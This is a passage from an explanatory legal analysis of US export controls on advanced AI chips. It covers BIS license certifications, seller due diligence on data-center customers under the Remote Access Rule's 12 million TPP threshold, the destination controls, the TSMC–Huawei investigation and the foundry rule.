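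For all three, the license requirement depends on knowing about the training and also on "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or by military intelligence. For example, a seller might know that a data center in Spain will train a model for a games company in Shenzhen. The policy statement gives the seller no reason to apply for a license unless it is also aware of a high probability that the model will go to, say, a Chinese military intelligence unit. Few sellers will ever have such evidence, which is probably why BIS suggests that cloud providers attest more broadly that they provide no chips for training on behalf of any company from those countries. A seller can check where a company is headquartered much more easily than it can find out how a trained model will be used.

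The provision on support covers people who sell nothing. "U.S. persons" include American citizens wherever they live and companies organized under American law. An American engineer working at a foreign data center could need a license to keep a training run going, even if every chip entered the country lawfully and none has moved since. The words "may assist" are broad, but the requirement applies only if the engineer knows of the military or weapons use.

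The BIS statement relied on "catch-all" controls already in the EAR, which cover items because of a dangerous use even when the items otherwise need no license. National Law Review described the statement as announcing "new end-use controls", but BIS presented it as an update to earlier advisory opinions. BIS added its view that access to advanced chips for training has the potential to enable such uses, so a seller can no longer claim to find that far-fetched. BIS also warned that it may put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support those uses, even if the companies have broken no rule. American suppliers generally can't serve listed parties without a license, so a foreign cloud provider can lose its access to chips without the government having to prove what the provider knew.

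The Remote Access Rule has since removed the need to show a military purpose when computing power exceeds the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. The policy statement still matters for smaller amounts of computing power and for the work of U.S. persons.

### Duties written into a license

Sellers who apply for a license have to commit themselves in writing. The rule of January 2026 on case-by-case review, as printed in the Federal Register, contains nine certifications for companies that want to send H200-class chips to users in China or Macau. Some protect American customers: for instance, the computing power that an applicant exports to China and Macau in a given chip may not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States. The others concern the recipient and the chips:

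- On customer screening, the applicant confirms that the chips are not for a military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use or user, and that the deal involves no party under certain BIS restrictions. It also obtains a description of the recipient's "Know Your Customer" procedures and submits it to BIS.
- On remote users, the applicant lists every intended cloud user that is in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. It confirms that no military or restricted party will get remote access.
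- If the recipient rents out computing power, the applicant verifies that it will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to users that the license does not disclose, or without permission from BIS. The recipient also may not give military or restricted parties remote access to any algorithm trained on them.
- On security, the applicant describes the physical protection of the recipient's site.
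- On testing, the applicant names the independent American laboratory that will review each shipment and submits its certificate to BIS before export. The laboratory may have no financial stake in the deal, and it checks processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity.

An applicant that neither provides the certification nor commits to submitting it before export faces a presumption of denial.

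Some of these duties demand more than others. In its introduction to the rule, BIS says the recipient must use "rigorous" screening procedures, but the regulation requires only a description of them and sets no minimum. If a Chinese data center truthfully described poor procedures, the applicant would still meet the requirement. BIS could then refuse the license, but it could not call the description false. The same is true of physical security. The testing requirement is much stricter, because the laboratory compares measurable properties of the chips with the figures in the application.

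A precise certificate makes a case easier to prove. Suppose an exporter lists three remote users, and the data center's invoices later show a fourth, in Shenzhen, that had booked capacity before the exporter applied. BIS can show that the list was wrong by comparing it with the invoices. If the exporter had instead sold the same chips to a data center in Spain without a license, BIS would still have to prove what the exporter knew after finding the fourth customer.

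BIS forbids applicants to misrepresent or conceal material facts in license applications and other export control documents. A license permits only the transaction it covers, on the conditions attached to it. If a license requires a laboratory certificate before export, and the exporter ships on Monday but receives the certificate on Wednesday, the two dates are enough to prove the breach, without evidence of what the sales staff suspected.

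The advantage shrinks where BIS can't easily check the facts. The agency says it "will routinely confirm the accuracy" of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. That is straightforward for a laboratory in the United States but hard for remote access inside a data center in China. Much of the information comes from the Chinese recipient, and under the general guidance, BIS lets exporters repeat a customer's statements in the documents they file unless red flags oblige them to verify. The invoices in the example would show that the list was wrong, but not whether the exporter or its customer had hidden the fourth user. An exporter that confirms nobody in the Chinese military "will" get access is also making a forecast, which may be honest when it signs and turn out wrong a year later.

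For ordinary sales, BIS recommended in May 2025 that the seller get a certification from the customer. This is valuable to an honest seller, but on its own it gives BIS less control over the deal than a statement that the exporter makes to the government. If the customer lies, the seller can use the certificate to prove that it asked, and the customer may be in a country where BIS has little power to act.

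### An order for 64 servers

A distributor in Texas receives an order for 64 servers, each with eight H200 chips, from a four-month-old trading company in Lisbon with a one-page website. The company wants the servers delivered to a data center outside Porto that has no website and no known customers. Shipping advanced chips to Portugal does not in itself require a license, so the distributor can ship unless the chips are really for a company from a D:5 country or Macau, or another end-use control applies. To ship to Malaysia, it would normally need a license even if neither exception applied. The same is true of the United Arab Emirates, for which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a new license requirement with an exception for preapproved entities.

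The order contains 512 chips, or about 8.2 million TPP. Even if the data center rented all of them to Chinese companies, they would fall short of the Remote Access Rule's 12 million threshold. About thirty more servers of the same kind would bring the total to that threshold. The count includes chips at linked data centers, so the distributor has to ask what other chips the operator runs.

| Red flag | What would resolve it | What the seller should keep |
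|---|---|---|
| The buyer is new and has never bought AI chips | A credible account of who founded it, who is paying and why it needs the servers now | Business license, proof of funding, notes of the conversation |
| A trading company has no evident use for 512 chips | The name and address of the end user, and a contract that covers these servers | The contract and a signed end-user certification |
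| The buyer has almost no online presence | Evidence of real business from someone other than the buyer, such as a bank or an established supplier | The references, and a note of how the seller checked them |
| Nobody has identified the ultimate parent | An ownership chart that reaches the top and agrees with the company registers | The chart, register extracts and the date of each search |
| The data center has no track record | Proof that the end user may operate there and that the site has enough power, cooling and space | Written attestation, power contract, report of a visit or audit |
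| Nobody has explained who will use the computing power | A statement of the planned use and, if the site will rent out capacity, how it screens its own customers | The statement and the data center's screening records |

If the buyer is only four months old, the seller resolves that red flag by finding an innocent explanation that fits everything else, such as that a Portuguese telecoms group created the company to equip one building. The group's accounts, the lease and the power contract should then point to the same project. The seller also needs evidence from outside the deal, because a certificate from a buyer it has reason to doubt mostly repeats the buyer's story. Even a complete set of signed forms proves very little if the supposed end user has never heard of the order. A visit to Porto would show whether there is a building with a power supply of the right size. Assuming 10 kilowatts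 per server, this order needs about 640 kilowatts before cooling.

A seller should check who is paying for the chips as carefully as who owns the buyer. Holland & Knight report that BIS now reads an older end-use control as covering sales in which a company from a D:5 country or Macau is the purchaser "directly or indirectly", even if someone else receives the chips. BIS says the control always had this meaning. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier data-center deals significant but contestable. The distributor would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading for a new sale. If a firm in Shenzhen is paying for the servers, the distributor should find out why before shipping them, and apply for a license if the Lisbon company is buying on that firm's behalf.

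The trading company may answer every question except the one about the data center's customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that under the new rule, being unable to provide enough information is a warning sign, just as refusing is. The distributor therefore has to settle the matter before shipping. If it ships without a license, it must tell the recipient that using the chips to serve listed companies above the threshold would require one, and it should keep a copy of that notice.

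A useful file contains the buyer's papers and a dated record, made before the shipment, of which red flags the staff saw, what they asked, what answers they got, and who decided to go ahead and why. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register refers to a five-year retention period for export records, so the distributor may have to produce the file after the staff who handled the sale have left. The record can also be used against the distributor. If an employee wrote "this looks like a front for Shenzhen" and the distributor shipped two days later with no further inquiry, the note would be strong evidence of knowledge.

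## What must a chip seller check about a data center's customers?

Section 744.24 of the EAR, which BIS added in the Remote Access Rule, required the distributor in Texas to ask who would rent the computing power in Porto. According to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China. Companies built data centers there to sell computing power to Chinese customers, who could still rent chips abroad at the time.

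Late in 2025, the Chinese internet company Tencent was the only customer for the Nvidia chips in a data center near Osaka, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*. The chips belonged to a Japanese company, Datasection, and the newspaper's sources named a Tokyo firm, NowNaw, as the intermediary. Datasection did not confirm who the customer was, but it said that the Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips. It had reserved most of its first 15,000 chips for Tencent for three years. If all 15,000 were Nvidia's B200 model, they would total about 540 million TPP, or 45 times the amount at which section 744.24 now requires a license.

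### The elements of section 744.24

A company needs a license under section 744.24 if every element in the table is present.

| Element | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Act | An export, reexport or transfer (in-country) |
| Item | Chips under ECCN 3A090 and computers under 4A090, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology |
| Place | A data center in any country outside the United States |
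| Amount | Access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, at one data center or across "linked data centers" |
| Customer | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country |
| Kind of access | Direct or indirect, "to or for" such companies |
| State of mind | "Knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the data center is providing this access or will provide it |

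No license exception applies, and BIS reviews applications case by case. The only chip-related item BIS left out is high-bandwidth memory (3A090.c), the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor.

The license requirement does not cover data centers inside the United States because, as National Law Review explains, a chip that stays there is neither exported nor transferred within a foreign country. A company from Beijing can rent 5,000 chips in Virginia without anyone needing a license under section 744.24, but the same rental in Sweden would require one.

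Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid the controls either. BIS usually makes an allowance for foreign-made products with a small share of American content, but in Note 2 to the new section it denies this allowance to companies that reexport or transfer American chips inside such products. Holland & Knight reports that the denial applies if the company has reason to know of the restricted use "at any point in the chain" of the product's development, production or use.

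The license requirement depends on what the data center does, not only on what the particular chips will do. Suppose a data center in Osaka already provides 15 million TPP to Chinese companies and orders another 200 chips for a Japanese hospital. As the section is worded, a seller that knows about the Chinese customers needs a license for the hospital's chips too, because they are going to a data center above the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest. An operator that did so, and shared no infrastructure between the sites, would have a good argument that the hospital's site is a different data center.

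### Counting to 12 million

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold of 12 million. Newer chips reach it in far smaller numbers. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips are enough, or 223 of its B300 chips. Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 chips each, so four racks of B300s would reach the threshold. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP in a year without a license, more than twice the threshold.

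Suppose an operator in Japan has several thousand H100 chips and rents 500 of them at its Osaka site to a Chinese-owned firm:

500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000 TPP

The operator is below the threshold. The firm then rents 300 more chips at the operator's site in Nagoya, which is linked to the one in Osaka:

300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600 TPP

7,916,000 + 4,749,600 = 12,665,600 TPP

The total is now above 12 million, so a seller that knows about both rentals needs a license to ship more covered chips to the operator. The example assumes the firm uses only a minority of the operator's chips, because BIS claims that an older control already requires a license, regardless of TPP, when a company from China is a data center's main user.

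Whether the Osaka and Nagoya sites count together depends on how the operator runs them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) summarizes the definition of linked data centers as those with physical or digital network connections that let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The sites are probably linked if a customer's job can start in Osaka and spill over to Nagoya when Osaka is busy, but probably not if they only share an owner and can exchange email. Many operators will fall in between, for instance by copying customers' files to a second site as a backup but never running jobs across both.

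BIS has also left unclear whether to add up the computing power of separate customers. If an operator rents 400 H100 chips to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, each has 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. In its introduction, BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another, so its wording supports either reading. Adding them up is safer for an operator and fits the purpose of the rule better, since two Chinese companies could otherwise rent separately and work on the same model.

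A further difficulty is that TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do over the length of a rental. An operator that gives a Chinese company 800 H100 chips for one afternoon appears to exceed the threshold, while one that gives it 700 for five years does not, although the longer rental allows far more computing. Operators whose customers take turns on the same chips will also have to decide how to count a chip that a Chinese company uses for two hours a day.

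The threshold applies to each data center or group of linked data centers, not to everything one customer rents. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100 chips from each of ten unconnected operators and use 7,000 chips, about 111 million TPP, without any operator exceeding the 12 million threshold. It would have trouble training one large model this way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. It could more easily run finished models for its customers or many small experiments. If the company connected the sites itself, they might become linked data centers without any operator knowing.

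### Note 3 and the presumption of knowledge

Under the general "Know Your Customer" guidance, a seller that sees no red flag may rely on what its customer says. BIS set a stricter standard for sales to data centers in Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1). To show that it lacks knowledge, the seller "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data center's own customer checks.

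The seller has to ask the data center's operator how it screens its customers and what the screening found, keep the answers, and be able to give them to BIS. The seller does not have to investigate every customer itself. BIS does not define "sufficient", but a copy of the operator's screening policy is unlikely to be enough by itself, since it describes what the operator intends to do, not who its customers are.

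The operator must also check whether anyone based in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, directly or through other companies. In its introduction, quoted by National Law Review, BIS explains that companies might otherwise avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". For example, a Shenzhen company could move its AI research team into a new Singapore company, give most of the shares to a trust, and claim that the new company has no Chinese parent.

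This check is broader than the license requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Suppose a fund in Shanghai holds 20 percent of a Singapore start-up whose founders live in Singapore and own the rest. The data center's checks should reveal the fund's stake. But a 20 percent shareholder is not ordinarily a parent, so renting 1,000 chips to the start-up should not require a license on that ground alone. The answer might change if the fund could also appoint most of the directors, because Holland & Knight think BIS may be treating control, and not only ownership, as enough to make someone an ultimate parent. A seller that learns of such a stake therefore has to find out what rights come with it.

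Under Note 3, a data center "declining or being unable to provide information sufficient to verify compliance" is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". The seller can overcome this presumption only by resolving the red flag before it proceeds. Under the note's wording, a customer list that raises no concerns would come too late if it arrived after the chips shipped.

In an ordinary end-use case, BIS has to show from the circumstances that the seller was aware of a high probability of a prohibited end use. If an operator refuses to answer the seller's question, BIS can presume that awareness, and the seller has to explain why it went ahead. Suppose a seller asks an operator in Warsaw, "Do any of your customers have Chinese owners?", and the operator replies that its customer list is confidential. Confidentiality is a normal commercial concern, and nine out of ten operators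 who give that answer might have nothing to hide, so without the presumption BIS could hardly prove awareness from the reply alone.

BIS expects a seller to obtain customer information even if the presumption does not strictly apply. A seller that never asks might argue that it doesn't apply, since a data center that nobody asked has neither declined nor been unable to answer. But without the information, the seller still can't show what it should be able to show under Note 3. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that suppliers cannot treat a lack of customer information as evidence that they need no license.

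If an operator won't answer questions about its customers, the seller can sometimes resolve the matter by arithmetic. An operator that has 300 H100 chips at its only site and orders 200 more will have 500 chips, or 7.9 million TPP, which is below the 12 million TPP threshold even if every customer is Chinese. The seller then needs proof of what hardware the operator has and whether the site is linked to others. At a larger site, an independent auditor could check customer records to confirm how much computing power goes to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. A contractual promise to stay below the threshold is also useful, but it relies on the word of an operator that wouldn't answer the seller's questions.

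### What the data center's operator must do

Section 744.24 also applies to operators that already have their chips. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer (in-country), and National Law Review notes that whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must then obtain the license. In the Japanese example, the operator needs a license before it lets the Chinese-owned firm have the extra 300 chips in Nagoya, even though the chips stay where they are. This applies even if the operator bought the chips lawfully, or bought them secondhand and had no part in the original export.

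An operator usually can't claim ignorance as easily as a chip seller, because it signs the rental contracts, allocates the chips and sends the invoices. If the Chinese-owned firm rents under its own name, the operator's billing records will probably show both the customer and the number of chips. The operator's knowledge is harder to prove if the user rents through an intermediary such as NowNaw.

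The chip seller, by contrast, is judged on what it knew when it shipped, so section 744.24 doesn't hold it responsible for a change of customers it had no reason to expect. But a seller that ships without a license must warn the buyer in advance. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) locates this duty in section 744.24(e). According to Jones Day, the seller must tell the buyer about the license requirement and that whoever uses or transfers the chips to serve the restricted companies above the threshold has to obtain the license. This notice makes it hard for the operator to claim later that it didn't know about the threshold.

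Operators that were already serving such companies before November 19, 2026, have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that they must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", a phrase that suggests BIS may cut off their supply of chips, though it does not rule out other penalties.

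The provision on existing services refers to a "significant volume of compute power" but does not expressly define it. This most naturally means more than 12 million TPP, because BIS uses the same idea to describe the main license requirement, and Morrison Foerster equate the two. An operator that applies in early December and has no answer from BIS by February 17 must choose between interrupting its customers' work and continuing without a license. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists the position of such applicants among the questions that BIS has left open. Datasection would have another option, because ServerNews reports that it can end its agreements if American policy changes.

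BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what products or videos to show a user. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content based on factors such as the user's past behavior. The exception requires an online report to BIS and does not cover systems that incorporate generative models, which produce text, images or other new material.

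A Chinese online retailer could rent 2,000 H100 chips in Ireland to recommend shoes to its customers. If it also used the chips at night to train a chatbot, it would no longer be using them exclusively for recommendations. BIS made the exception because it considers recommending products less of a threat to national security than training advanced models. That is a reasonable judgment about the software, but the same chips can do both jobs. An operator that rents out whole servers often can't see which job a customer is running, so it may have to rely on the customer's word.

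### A customer that trains models for a Chinese company

Suppose a Dutch AI laboratory with Dutch owners rents 1,000 H100 chips, about 15.8 million TPP, from a data center in Sweden. A phone maker in Shenzhen is paying the laboratory to train a language model on them. The data center checks who owns the laboratory but does not find the phone maker, which is a client rather than an owner.

The rental still falls under section 744.24 if the other elements are present. BIS explains in its introduction that access "for" a company from a D:5 country includes access for a customer elsewhere that trains AI models for that company, takes part in training them, or provides them to it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as looking through the direct customer. A chip seller that knows of the training contract therefore needs a license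 to supply the Swedish data center. The data center also needs a license if it takes on the work after it already has the chips.

The position of a seller that doesn't know about the contract is less certain. The ownership check in Note 3 would not reveal the contract, but the presumption depends on whether the information is enough to verify compliance with the whole end-use control, which includes work done for others. A careful seller would therefore also ask whether the data center requires its customers to say whom they train models for. The data center's existing contracts may not give it the right to demand that information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that the data center may have to amend them, and that its customers may have to amend their contracts with their own customers.

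The reference to providing models could cover much more than the training contract. Suppose the Dutch laboratory trains a model for its own purposes and sells 10,000 businesses access to it, including a toy company in Guangzhou. The laboratory is literally providing a model to a Chinese company. If all 1,000 chips counted as computing power "for" the toy company, almost any AI company with international sales could push its data center over the threshold.

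A narrower reading would count only the computing power that serves the Chinese customer. This fits the regulation better, because the 12 million TPP must be provided "to or for" the restricted companies, and hardly anyone would say that the laboratory rented 1,000 chips for one toy company among 10,000 customers. The contract with the phone maker would still count in full, because all the chips are used for its model. Many cases will be less clear, for example if the laboratory trains one model for general sale but the phone maker pays half the cost and chooses some of the training data.

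### A data center that may not name its clients

Suppose a data center's operator is willing to tell the seller who its clients are, but its country's law forbids it to give their names to outsiders. Note 3 treats "being unable" to provide sufficient information the same as declining to provide it, and that phrase has no exception for legal obstacles. The EAR also don't excuse a company from complying because another country's law conflicts with them. The presumption of knowledge can therefore apply even though nobody has done anything suspicious.

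The seller may still be able to satisfy Note 3 without the customers' names. The seller needs sufficient information about the data center's checks, including whether any customers have owners in the restricted countries. The operator could provide a table that identifies customers by number, listing each one's headquarters country, its ultimate parent's country, any stake held from a D:5 country or Macau, and the total processing performance (TPP) it can use. An independent auditor with lawful access to the names could confirm that the table matches the records.

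BIS might not consider this sufficient, because it could not check Customer 14 against its own intelligence. The operator might also be free to show the seller the table but not to let the seller pass it to an American agency. But Note 3 requires the seller to be able to provide the information. The seller should settle both points before it ships. If the law forbids even an anonymous summary, and the site is too large to resolve the matter by arithmetic, the seller must apply for a license or give up the sale.

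### Five countries where the destination is enough

The Remote Access Rule also contains a destination control for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, in section 742.6 of the EAR. Companies need a license to send covered chips to these countries or transfer them within one, even if the data center has no Chinese customers. The control does not apply if the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the transactions are reported every month. A&O Shearman notes that the Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

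The two license requirements apply independently. The table shows the result for a seller that sends 1,000 H100 chips to different operators.

| Operator and customers | License because of the destination? | License under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator in Johor; only Malaysian customers | Yes | No |
| US-headquartered operator in Johor; only American customers | No, but monthly reports | No |
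| US-headquartered operator in Johor; a Beijing company will rent all 1,000 chips | No, but monthly reports | Yes, if the seller has "knowledge" |
| Japanese operator in Osaka; a Beijing company will rent all 1,000 chips | No | Yes, if the seller has "knowledge" |

Morrison Foerster and Katten disagree about who must file the monthly reports. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file them, while Katten says the American-headquartered recipient must. Morrison Foerster's reading is more plausible, because the party that ships the chips is the one that would otherwise need the license. The seller will still depend on the recipient for some of the facts, so their contract should specify who supplies which information.

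They also differ on the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight include it among the destinations for which the rule creates a new license requirement, but the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names only the other five countries, both in its summary and in its description of the new destination control. According to Legal 500, most shipments of advanced chips to the Emirates do need a license, but under separate treatment that BIS introduced in July 2026 and preserved in the new rule. BIS reviews those applications under a presumption of approval, and a seller needs no license if the ultimate consignee and all end users are on a list of approved companies. Section 744.24 still applies, so even an approved company in Abu Dhabi needs a license to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

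Shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect have a conditional grace period of 30 days.

### Objections and BIS's reasons

Law firms that advise chip sellers and data centers have published several objections, mostly about the cost of finding out who uses the chips and the difficulty of knowing when a company has done enough. Some lawyers also doubt whether BIS has the legal authority to control remote access. Companies can submit their own objections during the comment period.

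The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls section 744.24 "onerous" to apply. It argues that operators will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers, and that the definition of linked data centers may be technically hard to apply. Measurement seems manageable where operators rent out whole chips, because they already count the chips for billing. The objection is stronger where customers share chips, and strongest for customers' customers, because the operator may have neither the information nor a contractual right to it.

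BIS's main answer is that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls". Shipping chips to a Shenzhen company's Frankfurt subsidiary already requires a license. If the subsidiary could rent chips in the building next door, that requirement would do little more than stop it from owning them. BIS argues that computing power on this scale can train and run models that help develop weapons, spy on computer networks, steal algorithms or spread disinformation.

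This explains why BIS wants to control remote access, but not why it set the threshold at 12 million TPP. According to ServerNews, a Datasection representative said at the end of 2025 that running AI models now took at least 10,000 B200 chips, up from 5,000 less than six months earlier. The threshold corresponds to 334 B200s. BIS could defend a low threshold by arguing that companies can split their rentals among several operators, and that a higher threshold would let them assemble more computing power this way. But a low threshold also covers many ordinary business customers whose work has no evident military value. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

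Operators also don't know how easily BIS will grant licenses. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not said which factors it will consider in its case-by-case review. A data center in Sweden can't tell a Chinese carmaker whether their contract is likely to last past February. Katten and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer both report that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the text, so BIS may also be slow to explain it.

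BIS justifies the five-country control by the risk of diversion. A license requirement lets officials examine a Malaysian buyer before the chips arrive, whereas section 744.24 depends largely on what the seller finds out. The license requirement also delays honest buyers, such as a Malaysian university, while an American company's subsidiary in Malaysia does not have to wait for a license. BIS is also putting pressure on governments by saying it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under American export controls.

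## What must chip factories and packagers check?

A company that sells finished chips knows what it is selling, even if it is unsure about the buyer. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may be unsure about both. It often ships only a bare die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Another company may then package the die by putting it, alone or with others, into a housing with electrical connections. The EAR call a foundry a "front-end fabricator" and a packaging company an "OSAT" (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test).

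The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in January 2025 that a foundry can't simply look at the design to tell whether a chip is controlled. The customer's contract may forbid the foundry to analyze the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The finished chip may also be more powerful than the die, because a customer can order a die that falls just below the controlled level and have a packager combine several of them.

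A foundry can't tell from a design who drew it, either. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* makes this point about TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, based in Taiwan.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

In the fall of 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Huawei is on the Entity List, so American rules restricted what TSMC could supply to it.

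Much of the rest comes from an April 2025 Reuters report, printed in The Japan Times (2025), that relied on two unnamed sources. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle. It also reported that a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B. The match suggests that Sophgo's dies ended up with Huawei, but it doesn't show how they got there or whether anyone at TSMC suspected it.

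TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025) cites analysts' estimate that TSMC made nearly 3 million matching chips. It also reports that a fine can reach twice the value of the unauthorized transactions, so a $1 billion penalty would imply at least $500 million in sales.

Tom's Hardware argues that the order should have raised suspicion. The die had tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, and must have been expensive to develop, yet the customer was a little-known company affiliated with a designer of bitcoin-mining hardware. The case resembles that of the bakery that orders lasers, though TSMC could answer that bitcoin-mining firms need custom chips too.

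The government's legal theory isn't public. If the die met the 3A090 thresholds by itself, sending it to China without a license would have breached a destination control, whatever TSMC knew. If the die met them only after packaging, or if the alleged violation is that TSMC supplied Huawei through Sophgo, the government would probably have to prove knowledge.

Cao (2025) reported in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that it was unclear how or when the investigation would end. No settlement, charge or closure appears to have become public since. As of early December 2026, the best-known case of a foundry making chips for a hidden customer had therefore led to no known penalty against the foundry.

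### A presumption about the chip

Before 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave foundries warning signs to look for. Under red flag 19, from October 2023, a foundry had reason to suspect that a product was controlled if it would contain high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever the customer claimed about its performance. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors, which the red flag did not cover, could also reach the 3A090 thresholds.

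BIS issued the foundry rule on January 16, 2025, a few months after the TechInsights discovery. In explaining the rule, BIS described companies that misstate what their chips can do and buy through intermediaries and shell companies, but it did not mention Sophgo or Huawei. Foundries and packagers had to comply from January 31.

When a foundry or packager exports, reexports or transfers an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", BIS now presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer meant it for data centers. The presumption covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or a newer node (a generation of manufacturing technology). It also covers logic chips with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. The presumption is very broad. The 16/14 nanometer node is about ten years old, and manufacturers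 use such chips in phones, televisions and cars, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* points out.

BIS chose the node as a test because a foundry always knows which one it is using. Unless the foundry or packager overcomes the presumption, it must follow every rule for 3A090.a chips, including the license requirements. The presumption binds only foundries and packagers, not later buyers. It concerns what the chip is, so a foundry gains nothing by honestly believing it is making a phone chip. The presumption in section 744.24, by contrast, concerns what a seller knows about a data center.

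### How a foundry overcomes the presumption

One way is to have a customer on BIS's list of "approved" designers, which began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Sony. Others can apply to a committee of several agencies, which considers their compliance record, ownership, history of buying advanced chips and ability to prevent diversion. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country are not eligible, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information.

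Approval lets the foundry rely on Nvidia's own figures for a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density when classifying it. Nvidia's data-center chips remain controlled even with this approval.

An "authorized" designer is one that BIS provisionally accepts but has not approved. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) sets out the conditions. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a close American ally (Country Groups A:1 and A:5), and neither the designer nor its ultimate parent's headquarters may be in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

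This status was always meant to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would also have had to apply for approval, and would have kept its status for only 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. A designer that applies on that day and gets no decision would lose its status at the end of June 2027.

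The other ways depend on counting transistors. If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, it can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation gives no figure for 2028. There is no list of approved foundries, as WilmerHale notes, so a foundry doesn't need BIS's approval to make this attestation.

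If another company packages the chip, that company must make the attestation and be on BIS's list of approved packagers. The list began with 24 companies, including Amkor, Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

Nobody has to count the transistors one by one. The foundry multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors that the node can fit into a square millimeter, and then adds up all the dies in the package. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a die of 250 square millimeters counts as:

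250 × 100 million = 25 billion transistors

A die with 25 billion transistors is below the limit of 30 billion when packaged alone, but two in one package total 50 billion and exceed it. The attestation therefore has to come from a company that knows what the finished package will contain.

### Vetting and quarterly reports

Foundries also have to vet authorized designers and report on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security provides a form with questions about whether the designer is a legitimate business and whether any party to the deal is on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the government's lists of restricted parties. Other questions cover general red flags, such as a party that seems to be paying too much. Before going ahead, the foundry must look further into any "yes" that it can't explain.

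Within one month after each quarter ends, the foundry must send BIS the form, the designer's contact details, and the name, model and quantity of each chip that falls under 3A090.a or that BIS presumes to fall under it. BIS gave this job to the foundries because many companies design such chips but only a few can make them. Once BIS approves a designer, the foundry no longer has to file these reports, but it must keep checking the customer.

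### What BIS narrowed in November 2026

BIS's Remote Access Rule closed the transistor-count routes to many designers. According to National Law Review, an attestation from the foundry or an approved packager no longer overcomes the presumption if the designer is located in a country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The same applies if the designer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. A designer in Singapore therefore loses these routes even if its parent is German.

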